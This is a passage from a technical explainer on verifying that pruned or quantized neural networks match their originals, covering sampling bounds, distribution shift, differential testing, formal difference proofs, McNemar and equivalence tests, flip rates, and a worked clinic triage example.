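The claim places no limit on the changes within that last 1%. Covering 99.9% of cases takes a sample of 2,995, and covering 99.99% takes 29,956. Covering all of them would require replacing 0.99 with 1 in the formula, but $1^n$ never falls to 0.05. No number of random cases is enough, because a larger change can always occur in a set of inputs too rare to appear in the sample. In the earlier example of a neuron with a rare input, pruning caused an error of 20 on one case in 1,000. A sample of 299 cases would include no such case 74% of the time, and the largest observed error would then be 0.

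The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Tokens from one long answer are not, since they share a subject and a prompt, so 299 tokens from one answer give almost no evidence about other answers. For a language model, a case should be a whole answer or document, scored by the largest change on any of its tokens. The tester also has to draw the cases from the inputs that the claim covers, and the result may no longer hold if those inputs later change.

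### When the inputs shift

The most direct evidence on pruning and changed inputs comes from tests of image classifiers. Liebenwein and colleagues measured how much of a network they could prune before its error rose by more than half a percentage point, a quantity they call the prune potential. They pruned by weight size, retrained the networks, and tested them on ordinary images and on images with corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and snow.

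| Network and training images | Ordinary images | Changed images, average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 looked equally easy to prune on ordinary images, but VGG16 tolerated much less pruning once the images changed. ResNet20's prune potential fell almost to zero with some kinds of noise, even though people could still easily recognise the pictures.

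These figures can exaggerate the damage, because a rise in error of 0.6 points is enough to exceed the limit. Liebenwein and colleagues therefore also measured how much more accuracy the pruned ResNet20 lost than the original when the images changed. The extra loss reached about 2 points when they pruned single weights and 3 points when they pruned whole filters (the neurons of an image network). This average loss is moderate, but a test on ordinary images would not show it.

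Retraining the networks on corrupted images restored much of the lost prune potential. The researchers used nine corruptions for retraining and others for testing, but both sets included noise, blur, weather and digital effects. They suspect that a different kind of change would do more harm, and they advise moderate pruning for anyone who knows only some of the changes a network will face.

Hooker and colleagues also tested their ImageNet networks on corrupted pictures. The table shows accuracy for unpruned networks and for networks with 70% and 90% of their weights removed:

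| Pictures | Unpruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned | Points lost at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 4.1 |
| Contrast changed | 42.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 4.3 |
| Brightness changed | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 5.4 |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 5.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 12.6 |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 39.9% | 30.8% | 13.0 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 16.9 |

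The paper concludes that pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to corruption. In percentage points, this is clear only for the three kinds of noise. For the other corruptions, 90% pruning lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points, close to the 4.1 points lost on ordinary pictures. The effect looks more general in the paper because each loss is divided by the unpruned network's accuracy, which makes the same number of points look larger on a harder test. The text attributes the largest relative drop, 40%, to shot noise, but the paper's table gives that figure for impulse noise.

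Dividing by the original accuracy is even more misleading for ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs that other researchers selected because they are very hard to classify. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, a relative loss of 60%, but this was a drop from about 67 correct pictures to 27. The unpruned networks already misclassified more than 99% of the pictures, so the test provides little evidence about abilities that pruning might have destroyed.

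There is less evidence of this kind for language models. Khan and Tiwari's small text model changed far more of its choices on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, mostly after quantization. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, performance across languages fell a little more slowly after calibration on general web text than on mathematics. Neither result shows how a pruned language model will handle a kind of request missing from its tests.

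### Searching for disagreements

Random sampling mostly tests inputs on which the two models agree. A search program instead uses each result to choose the next input. Xie and colleagues (2019) built DiffChaser to find inputs on which a network and its compressed version give different answers. It makes small changes to ordinary test inputs, keeps the changed versions with small decision margins because the models are most likely to disagree on those, and then changes them again. The program needs only the models' outputs, not their weights.

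Tian and colleagues later built DFLARE, which looks for changes to an image that widen the difference between the outputs of the original and compressed models or produce outputs unlike any it has already found. In tests on 21 compressed image classifiers, it needed less than 2% of the model runs DiffChaser needed to find a disagreement.

The target of the search determines what kind of disagreement it finds. Searching for small margins finds flips quickly, but they are often trivial. Someone worried about large changes should search for a large total variation or for a serious change in the answer, such as a refusal that turns into compliance.

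One confirmed example disproves a claim that pruning never causes a certain failure, so using a program to search for one is much more efficient than sampling. The search can't show how common the failure is, because the program deliberately looks for unusual inputs. Some of these may never occur in use, such as an image with a noise pattern that no camera would produce. If the search finds nothing, it may have missed the inputs that cause the failure.

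### Proving a limit

A proof can cover every input in a region, including those that no sample or search would reach. The simplest kind replaces each input with an interval and works out how large or small the outputs could become. Take two inputs $a$ and $b$, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network

$$f(a,b) = 3\max(0,\,2a+0.1b) + 3\max(0,\,2a-0.1b).$$

Magnitude pruning removes the weights 0.1 and −0.1, which leaves

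$$g(a,b) = 3\max(0,\,2a) + 3\max(0,\,2a).$$

Bounding the two networks separately gives a bound on their difference that is too loose to be useful. Each hidden neuron of $f$ lies between 0 and 2.1, so $f$ lies between 0 and 12.6, while $g$ lies between 0 and 12. Subtracting these intervals shows only that $f - g$ lies between −12 and 12.6, because the calculation doesn't account for both networks receiving the same $a$.

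Following the difference through the network works much better:

1. Before the maximum, the two versions of the first neuron differ by $0.1b$ and those of the second by $-0.1b$. Both differences lie between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. Taking the maximum with 0 can't increase the distance between two numbers, so the differences still lie between −0.1 and 0.1.
3. Multiplying each by 3 and adding them gives a total difference between −0.6 and 0.6.

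This limit is still too wide, because step 3 allows both neurons to rise together, although $b$ pushes them in opposite directions. Splitting the range of $b$ at zero narrows it. If $b$ is between 0 and 1, the first difference is between 0 and 0.1 and the second is between −0.1 and 0, so the total is between −0.3 and 0.3. The same limits hold for the total when $b$ is between −1 and 0. The true difference ranges from 0 to 0.3 and reaches 0.3 when $a = 0$ and $b$ is 1 or −1.

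If a system accepts a case when $f$ is above 6, pruning can change the decision only when $f$ is within 0.3 of 6. A sample might have wrongly suggested that the two networks always agree, because they differ only when $a$ is very close to zero, which happens on 2.5% of inputs if all values are equally likely. A search that started at $a = 1$ and made tiny changes would find no difference between the networks to guide it.

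Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) used this approach in a program called ReluDiff. It tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer and, if the resulting limit is too wide, splits the input region and tries again. They tested it on quantized, not pruned, networks, whose weights they had rounded from 32 bits to 16. One set, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, had five inputs and 300 hidden neurons per network. The largest network, which read handwritten digits, had four layers of 1,024 neurons.

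VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to pruned networks. It tracks which inputs cause each difference, so that opposite effects of the same input can cancel in the calculation, as the effects of $b$ do in the example. It can also prove the more practical claim that the pruned network gives the same answer wherever the original is confident enough. Such a proof can cover a large part of the possible inputs, whereas many earlier proofs covered only small regions around chosen examples. On pruned networks that classify particle collisions for CERN, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier.

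Proofs become harder as networks grow, because the limits widen from layer to layer and the program has to split the region more often. Halving each input's range once gives 32 regions for five inputs, but $2^{784}$ for a 28 by 28 pixel picture, so the program has to choose its splits carefully. Llama2-7B is far larger than any network in the ReluDiff experiments, with 32 layers that each have about 11,000 hidden neurons as well as attention heads. Its inputs are also sequences of separate tokens, so even a proof about small numerical changes around one prompt wouldn't cover the same request in different words.

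## Testing the average and the single cases together

Proofs don't yet work for large language models, so people usually decide whether to release a pruned one by testing it on a limited set of held-out cases. They can use the same cases to check whether average accuracy stayed close enough to the original model's and to look for harm on single cases or in particular groups.

### Do harmful flips outnumber beneficial ones?

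McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the flips to decide whether accuracy has really changed. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their accuracies. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted the test to compressed language models. Their version looks only for losses:

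1. Count the harmful flips, $b$, and the beneficial ones, $c$.
2. Assume that accuracy hasn't changed. Each flip is then equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin.
3. Calculate the probability of getting at least $b$ harmful flips out of $b+c$:

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{b+c}}\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}.$$

4. If $p$ is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5%, conclude that accuracy has fallen.

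For example, if 7 flips are harmful and 1 is beneficial, $p$ is 3.5%, because 9 of the 256 possible sequences of eight flips have at least 7 harmful ones.

Comparing the two accuracies as if the models had answered different questions would be much less sensitive than comparing them question by question, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for two models with about 50% accuracy and a flip rate of 10%, this mistake overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so real losses could be mistaken for noise.

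The strength of the evidence depends on $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$, so the same net loss is harder to detect when more answers flip. A net loss of 100 cases is very strong evidence if it comes from 150 harmful and 50 beneficial flips. If it comes from 5,050 harmful and 4,950 beneficial flips, chance alone would produce a loss at least as large about one time in six.

Since only flips count, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers. On 5,604 questions the result never changed. Dropping these nearly halved the test and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by a 4-bit version of the model. This works well for measuring the average but poorly for finding large changes on single cases, because the 356 discarded flips occurred where the original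 model's result had been most stable and may be the ones most worth reading.

Scores can be fractional when a test gives partial credit, or when a model draws its answers at random and a tester averages several runs of each question. For such scores, Kübler and colleagues take the difference between the two models on each question, reverse the signs of these differences at random, and calculate the mean. They repeat this many times, and $p$ is roughly the share of random means at least as large as the real one. It would be wrong to count repeated runs as separate questions, because this can lower $p$ without any new evidence. With 12 harmful and 8 beneficial flips, $p$ is 25%, but ten identical runs would turn these into 120 and 80, and $p$ would drop to about 0.3%.

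### Is the net change small enough?

A high $p$ doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. Suppose a pruned model answers 100 questions, with 8 harmful flips and 4 beneficial ones. Its accuracy falls by 4 points, but $p$ is 19%, so McNemar's test detects no loss. The data are compatible with no loss and with a loss of more than 9 points. Testing fewer cases makes a significant result less likely, so if "no significant difference" counted as proof of equivalence, almost any model could pass a small enough test.

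An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models are alike. Singh uses the standard form, which consists of two one-sided tests. One has to rule out a loss larger than the tolerance, and the other a gain larger than the tolerance. In practice, both amount to checking a single interval:

1. Declare the tolerance, $m$, before running the models.
2. Calculate the loss, $L=(b-c)/n$. This is the net change with its sign reversed.
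3. Calculate its standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n-L^2}{n}}.$$

4. Form the 90% interval, $L \pm 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$. It leaves 5% on each side, one for each of the two tests.
5. If the whole interval lies between $-m$ and $m$, accept that the models are equivalent within the tolerance. If the whole interval lies above $m$, the loss is too large. Otherwise the test hasn't settled the matter.

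In the example with 100 questions, the interval runs from −1.7 to 9.7 points, so we can't tell whether the difference is within a tolerance of 2 points. This is common. In Singh's survey of public records, about 70% of comparisons could show neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

The two tests can also both succeed. When Kübler and colleagues used 8-bit numbers for the attention calculations of Llama-3.3-70B, its accuracy fell by 0.29 points. McNemar's test detected the loss ($p$ = 2.5%), and the 90% interval for the loss, about 0.05 to 0.52 points, was well within a tolerance of 2 points. The model was slightly worse, but the loss was too small to matter to someone who had declared that tolerance.

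### How many cases a tolerance needs

Singh gives the number of cases needed as

$$n = \frac{2.486^2 \times \text{flip rate}}{\text{tolerance}^2}.$$

The 2.486 is the sum of 1.645 and 0.841. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly accepting a model to 5%, and the 0.841 is meant to give a model with no net change an 80% chance of passing. The formula includes the flip rate because every flip changes the difference in correct answers by one, up or down. With a flip rate of 12% and a tolerance of 2 points, the formula gives 1,855 cases.

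The 80% chance of passing applies only when the test has to rule out a loss of more than 2 points but not a gain. The full equivalence test also has to rule out a gain of more than 2 points. With 1,855 cases, a model with no net change fails each part 20% of the time, so it passes both only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% means replacing 2.486 with 2.926, which gives 2,570 cases.

| Flip rate | Tolerance | Cases to rule out a larger loss | Cases to show equivalence |
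|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 773 | 1,071 |
| 12% | 2 points | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 21% | 2 points | 3,246 | 4,497 |
| 12% | 1 point | 7,420 | 10,277 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of cases needed. All these figures assume that the true net change is zero. If a model has really lost 1 point and the tolerance is 2, it is only 1 point from failing, so the test needs as many cases as it would for a tolerance of 1 point with no true change.

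The number of test cases needed depends on the flip rate, which differs between benchmarks. At typical flip rates for quantized models, Singh's formula gives 2,164 cases for MMLU and 749 for GPQA at a tolerance of 2 points. A pruned model may have a much higher flip rate, so someone testing one should first estimate its rate from a few hundred cases.

### Flips in an unchanged model

Pruning does not cause all flips. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order can depend on the hardware, the software and which other requests the computer processes at the same time. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model chooses.

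Kübler and colleagues measured these flips on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, using the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested quantized versions, and a pruned and distilled version of the base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

| What changed | Flip rate | Loss (points) | McNemar $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same command run again) | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
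| One graphics processor instead of eight | 2.4% | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| A different type of processor | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| Different software | 2.8% | −0.08 | 0.79 |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention calculations | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Pruned and distilled (base form) | 21.0% | 2.59 | below $10^{-18}$ |

The rerun flip rate of 1.3% is an average over benchmarks with very different rates. Of the 331 flips, 328 were on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, where the rate was 6.6%. The other five benchmarks had three flips in 20,282 questions. MATH solutions are long, which gives noise more chances to change the result. A tester therefore has to measure the rerun flip rate separately for each kind of task, because subtracting 1.3% everywhere would attribute too many flips to pruning on MATH and too few elsewhere.

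Both models also need to be tested with the same hardware, software and scoring rules. Singh rescored the same text from a small model using a different rule to extract the final answer, and the model's measured accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 23.2% to 56.6%. In a small study of five changes to the test settings, each change flipped between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many results as quantizing the model did.

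### Whether flips are a reason to reject a model

Kübler and colleagues argue that flips alone are no reason to reject a compressed model. Their best evidence is the pair of 8-bit versions in the table, which had almost the same flip rate although only one lost accuracy. A fixed limit on flips would also miss real losses. Two 8-bit versions of the 70B model flipped only 4.2% of results but lost 0.29 and 0.61 points, and McNemar's test detected both losses. Kübler and colleagues also see no principled starting assumption for a test of flips. A model that hasn't lost accuracy should have equal numbers of harmful and beneficial flips, but theory doesn't determine how many flips it should have in total.

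They compare their test with a rule that rejects any model with a flip rate of 5% or more, a figure they take from Dutta and colleagues. But the sentence they took it from describes the size of the flip rates found and doesn't propose a pass mark. Dutta and colleagues say flips are only a warning and may or may not lead to visible harm in a particular use. They want people to report flips because a compressed model is meant as a drop-in replacement. Singh adds that readers need the flip rate to work out whether a test had enough cases to support a claim of equivalence.

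Kübler and colleagues are right that a flip rate can't show whether a model got worse on average, and that any limit on flips must allow for numerical noise. But they go too far when they suggest that rejecting the first 8-bit version for its flips might be a false alarm. That is true if only accuracy matters, but the version changed 393 of 5,761 results on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, while rerunning the original model changed none. Someone who needs the same answers as before would have good reason to reject the 8-bit version.

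The rerun also supplies the missing starting assumption. A tester can run the original model twice and the pruned model once, then count the cases that flip only in the pruned model and those that flip only in the rerun. If pruning changes no more results than numerical noise does, the two counts should be about equal, and the coin-toss calculation works as before. Hardware and other settings should vary in the rerun as much as they will in use, because an exact repeat may understate the noise.

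The results for the pruned model show why both kinds of number are needed:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Pruned accuracy | Harmful flips | Beneficial flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 46.4% | 46.5% | 636 | 641 |
| GPQA (science) | 29.6% | 28.5% | 195 | 182 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 8.0% | 13.3% | 27 | 56 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 19.0% | 12.7% | 632 | 316 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.9% | 29.4% | 1,428 | 1,006 |
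| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 38.5% | 46.6% | 63 | 124 |

On BBH, accuracy rose slightly, although the pruned model missed 636 of the 2,674 questions that the original had answered correctly. On MATH, it failed 632 of the 951 problems that the original had solved. The overall loss of 2.6 points is clearly statistically significant, but a reader could not infer either figure from it.

The flips don't measure lost ability exactly, though. The original model was often wrong, so some of its right answers were probably lucky guesses. Kübler and colleagues also didn't rerun this base version, and some of the changes may come from the distillation rather than the pruning. A high flip rate is therefore a good reason to look at the flipped cases, but it is a reason to reject the model only if the use requires stable answers or the flipped cases matter.

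### One decision, worked through

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency and wants to replace it with a pruned version. Before the test, the clinic writes down its limits:

- Over all messages, the 90% interval for the loss must stay within 2 points.
- McNemar's test must not detect a loss in any of 20 named groups, with the total risk of a false alarm held to 5%.
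- The flip rate must not exceed 15%, and the clinic will measure the rerun flip rate beside it.
- Two nurses will read the 50 messages with the largest changes. A single missed emergency that the original model caught will stop the release until someone has explained it.

The test uses 5,000 messages, of which 200 describe a possible emergency. Pruning causes 300 harmful flips and 280 beneficial ones:

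| Messages | Cases | Harmful flips | Beneficial flips | Loss (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 300 | 280 | 0.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 |
| Possible emergencies | 200 | 24 | 2 | 11 | 7.0 to 15.0 |
| Others | 4,800 | 276 | 278 | −0.04 | −0.8 to 0.8 |

For all messages, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.116-0.004^2}{5000}}\approx 0.0048,$$

or 0.48 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.8 points on either side of the loss. The interval lies well within the tolerance, and McNemar's test gives a $p$ of about 0.2. The flip rate of 11.6% is also below the limit. On these numbers alone, the clinic would release the pruned model.

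Among the possible emergencies, the probability of at least 24 harmful flips out of 26 is

$$\frac{\binom{26}{24}+\binom{26}{25}+\binom{26}{26}}{2^{26}}=\frac{325+26+1}{67{,}108{,}864}\approx 0.000005.$$

Noise can't explain this. If a rerun of the original flipped 1.5% of messages, about three of these 200 would change, and they would be as likely to change for the better as for the worse. On the other 4,800 messages, the pruned model got two more right than the original, so the whole net loss comes from the group where mistakes are most dangerous. The clinic shouldn't release the pruned model, because it passes the test of average error but fails the test of single cases.

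The result would have been harder to judge if it had been less extreme. With 8 harmful and 2 beneficial flips among the emergencies, $p$ would be 5.5% and the interval would run from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which neither proves a loss nor rules out a serious one. The clinic should decide in advance how to handle such a result. For emergencies, the sensible rule is to keep the original model until the clinic has tested enough cases to decide. If 5% of cases flip, as in this example, ruling out a loss of more than 2 points would require about 773 emergency cases.

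Even a net loss can be the wrong measure for emergencies, because one correctly sorted message doesn't make up for another patient's missed heart attack. The clinic could instead set a limit on harmful flips alone. With 24 harmful flips out of 200, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least about 8%.

### Testing many groups

To hold the total risk of a false alarm to 5%, the clinic can divide that risk equally among the 20 groups, which lowers the threshold for $p$ to 0.25%. The emergency group's $p$ is far below this threshold.

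Kübler and colleagues describe a less cautious test, the max drop test. It calculates $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ for every group and takes the largest value, 4.3, which comes from the emergencies. A computer then sets the direction of every flip in every group by a simulated coin toss and again takes the largest value. After many rounds, $p$ is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one.

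In their simulations, this method was best when only one of several benchmarks got worse, while adding up the flips from all benchmarks was best when all got slightly worse. A third method, which combines the separate $p$ values, did reasonably well in both situations. A real example is Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights but 16-bit calculations. It had 577 harmful and 549 beneficial flips over all six benchmarks ($p$ = 21%), but 17 harmful and 4 beneficial flips on GPQA, and the max drop test gave a $p$ of 1.4%. This could still be a chance result because they tested many versions, and a second test similar to GPQA would be needed to check.

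The clinic needs the correction when it searches the groups for losses. It wouldn't need one if it instead required every group to pass its own equivalence test. A model with an unacceptable loss in some group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and adding tests for other groups can't raise its chance of passing them all. However, a good model would have many more chances to fail.

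None of these calculations works for a group that the tester found by looking at the flips. Among hundreds of flipped messages, some word or subject will always seem overrepresented. A group found this way is a hypothesis, and the tester needs new cases to test it.

### Reading the largest changes

Someone also has to read individual cases, because no list of groups will be complete. *Compress and Compare*, a program by Boggust and colleagues, lets people sort cases or whole classes by how much a compressed model's results differ from the original's. They can measure the difference by changed answers, KL divergence or other metrics.

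Both tests have been tried on image classifiers that decide whether a celebrity is blond. Pruning 99% of the weights raised the number of errors by 145.5% for men and 64.9% for everyone else. When the same people were grouped by age, errors rose by 96.5% for those not labelled young and 72.3% for those labelled young. Such percentages can exaggerate the difference between groups if one had few errors before pruning. Sorting single images by how much pruning changed the model's predictions needed no group labels, and it found people with silver hair and people whose hair was partly hidden by a hat. A reviewer could use these as groups in the next test.

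Reviewers should see the two answers without knowing which model wrote each, because they may look harder for faults in an answer they know came from the pruned model. Besides the largest changes, which show how bad the damage can get, they should read a random sample of the flips to see what a typical one looks like.

### What a published claim should include

A clinic that tests a model itself has all the results it needs. Someone who downloads a pruned model has only what its maker published. Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines for such claims:

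1. Declare a tolerance.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that tolerance.
3. Report the flip rate beside the net change.
4. State how many cases the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release both models' results on every case.

Line 4 would have shown that the comparison of two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B used too few problems. Correctness differed between the versions in 17.66% of cases, so with a tolerance of 2 points, the formula gives a required sample of 2,730 problems. The test had 1,000, so the 0.58-point gap couldn't establish that the versions were equivalent.

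None of the 16 published claims in Singh's audit met even the first requirement. Ten expressed equivalence only in words such as "negligible", and the other six included a measured result. None came with case-by-case results for the tasks it covered, although three came with such results for other tasks. Five came with too little information for any calculation.

Ten of the remaining 11 papers used enough cases, assuming a tolerance of 2 points and flip rates from similar models. The paper that introduced GPTQ used 1,838 cases, fewer than the 2,010 the formula required, but 1,838 would have been enough at a slightly lower assumed flip rate. These results use the formula for a 60% chance of passing the full equivalence test, so more papers might have fallen short under a stricter requirement.

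The count also depended on the tolerance. For ten days, Singh's published figure was four insufficient claims, because the calculation treated each source's largest reported difference as its tolerance. Singh later acknowledged this mistake, which anyone who has to guess a tolerance after the fact could make. The audit covers a small sample from one author, who used language models to extract the details and resolved their disagreements by hand. It can't show how common such gaps are elsewhere.

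Four of the five lines concern the average or the total number of flips. The clinic's pruned model could satisfy all four, with a declared tolerance, a passed equivalence test, a published flip rate of 11.6% and more than enough cases. An outsider could find the 24 emergencies only from the case-by-case results, and only if the cases were labelled or someone read them. A claim about a pruned model should therefore also name the groups its makers tested and give the harmful and beneficial flips in each.

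### After a failure

Sometimes a small error in the pruning causes most of the damage. Boggust and colleagues removed the smallest 10% of the weights from T5-Large, a language model with 775 million weights, and its score on a question-answering test fell from 90.5% to 4%. The model had begun to repeat words from the passage. Using their program, they found that the normalization layers, which keep the network's internal signals at a standard size, had changed the most. Putting the original weights back in those layers fully restored the score, even after pruning 30% of the other weights. Checking which layers changed is therefore a useful first step before trying fixes that take more work.

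If the damage isn't confined to a few layers, the next option is a pruning method that tries to preserve the original outputs. The method by Chee and colleagues does this by using the remaining neurons to reproduce the effect of each deleted one. Suppose that on every image in the calibration data, neuron 3 produces twice the output of neuron 1 plus half that of neuron 2, and the next layer multiplies it by 4. Removing neuron 3 then changes nothing on those images if the next layer's weight for neuron 1 rises by 8 and its weight for neuron 2 by 2. Real neurons fit such formulas only approximately, so the method removes the neurons that fit with the smallest error.

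Chee and colleagues left one of CIFAR-10's ten classes out of the calibration data and halved the computation of an image classifier. Their method lost only a few points of accuracy on the missing class. Magnitude pruning lost nearly all accuracy on that class, and retraining without the class didn't restore it. The comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because magnitude pruning had damaged far more than the missing class. Before retraining, the magnitude-pruned network agreed with the original on only about 10% of images, no better than chance.

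Results on ImageNet were less one-sided. Combined with a second compression method and a little retraining, their method agreed with the original on 90.9% of images, but the second method alone reached 90.4%. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the average squared error, and only for inputs like those in the calibration data, so it doesn't rule out a large change on a rare case.

Distillation can repair a model after pruning. The pruned model learns to match the original's probabilities, so the training messages don't need labels, and a clinic could use thousands of old ones. But the usual training loss is also an average, so emergencies, which are 4% of the messages, may contribute little to it. Choosing the training messages so that half are emergencies gives them much more influence but risks new errors on ordinary messages. Distillation also teaches the pruned model the original's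 mistakes. It guarantees little by itself, since the pruned model that flipped 21% of results in the tests by Kübler and colleagues had already been distilled.

A third option is to leave the pruned model as it is and send the affected cases to the original. If the pruned model costs half as much per message and 4% of messages go to the original, the average cost rises from 50% to 52% of what it was before pruning. In the example, this would undo all 24 harmful flips among the emergencies, except any caused by numerical noise.

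This works only if something can recognise the affected cases before the pruned model answers them. A filter that caught 90% of emergencies would still miss two or three of the 24 harmful flips. It is easier to forward the messages on which the pruned model has low confidence, but pruning can make a model give wrong answers with high confidence, and those cases would never reach the original. The original also has to stay available, which takes up memory and could be impossible on a phone, where lack of memory may have been the reason for pruning.

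The clinic has to test whichever repair it chooses on fresh cases, not only on the 24 emergencies that prompted it. The new test should keep the old limits and cover all messages, because a repair can move the damage to another group. If the clinic tries three repairs in turn, each with an unacceptable loss and a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that one of them passes is about 14%. Lowering the chance for each repair to 1.7% brings the total back to 5%, but each test then needs more cases.
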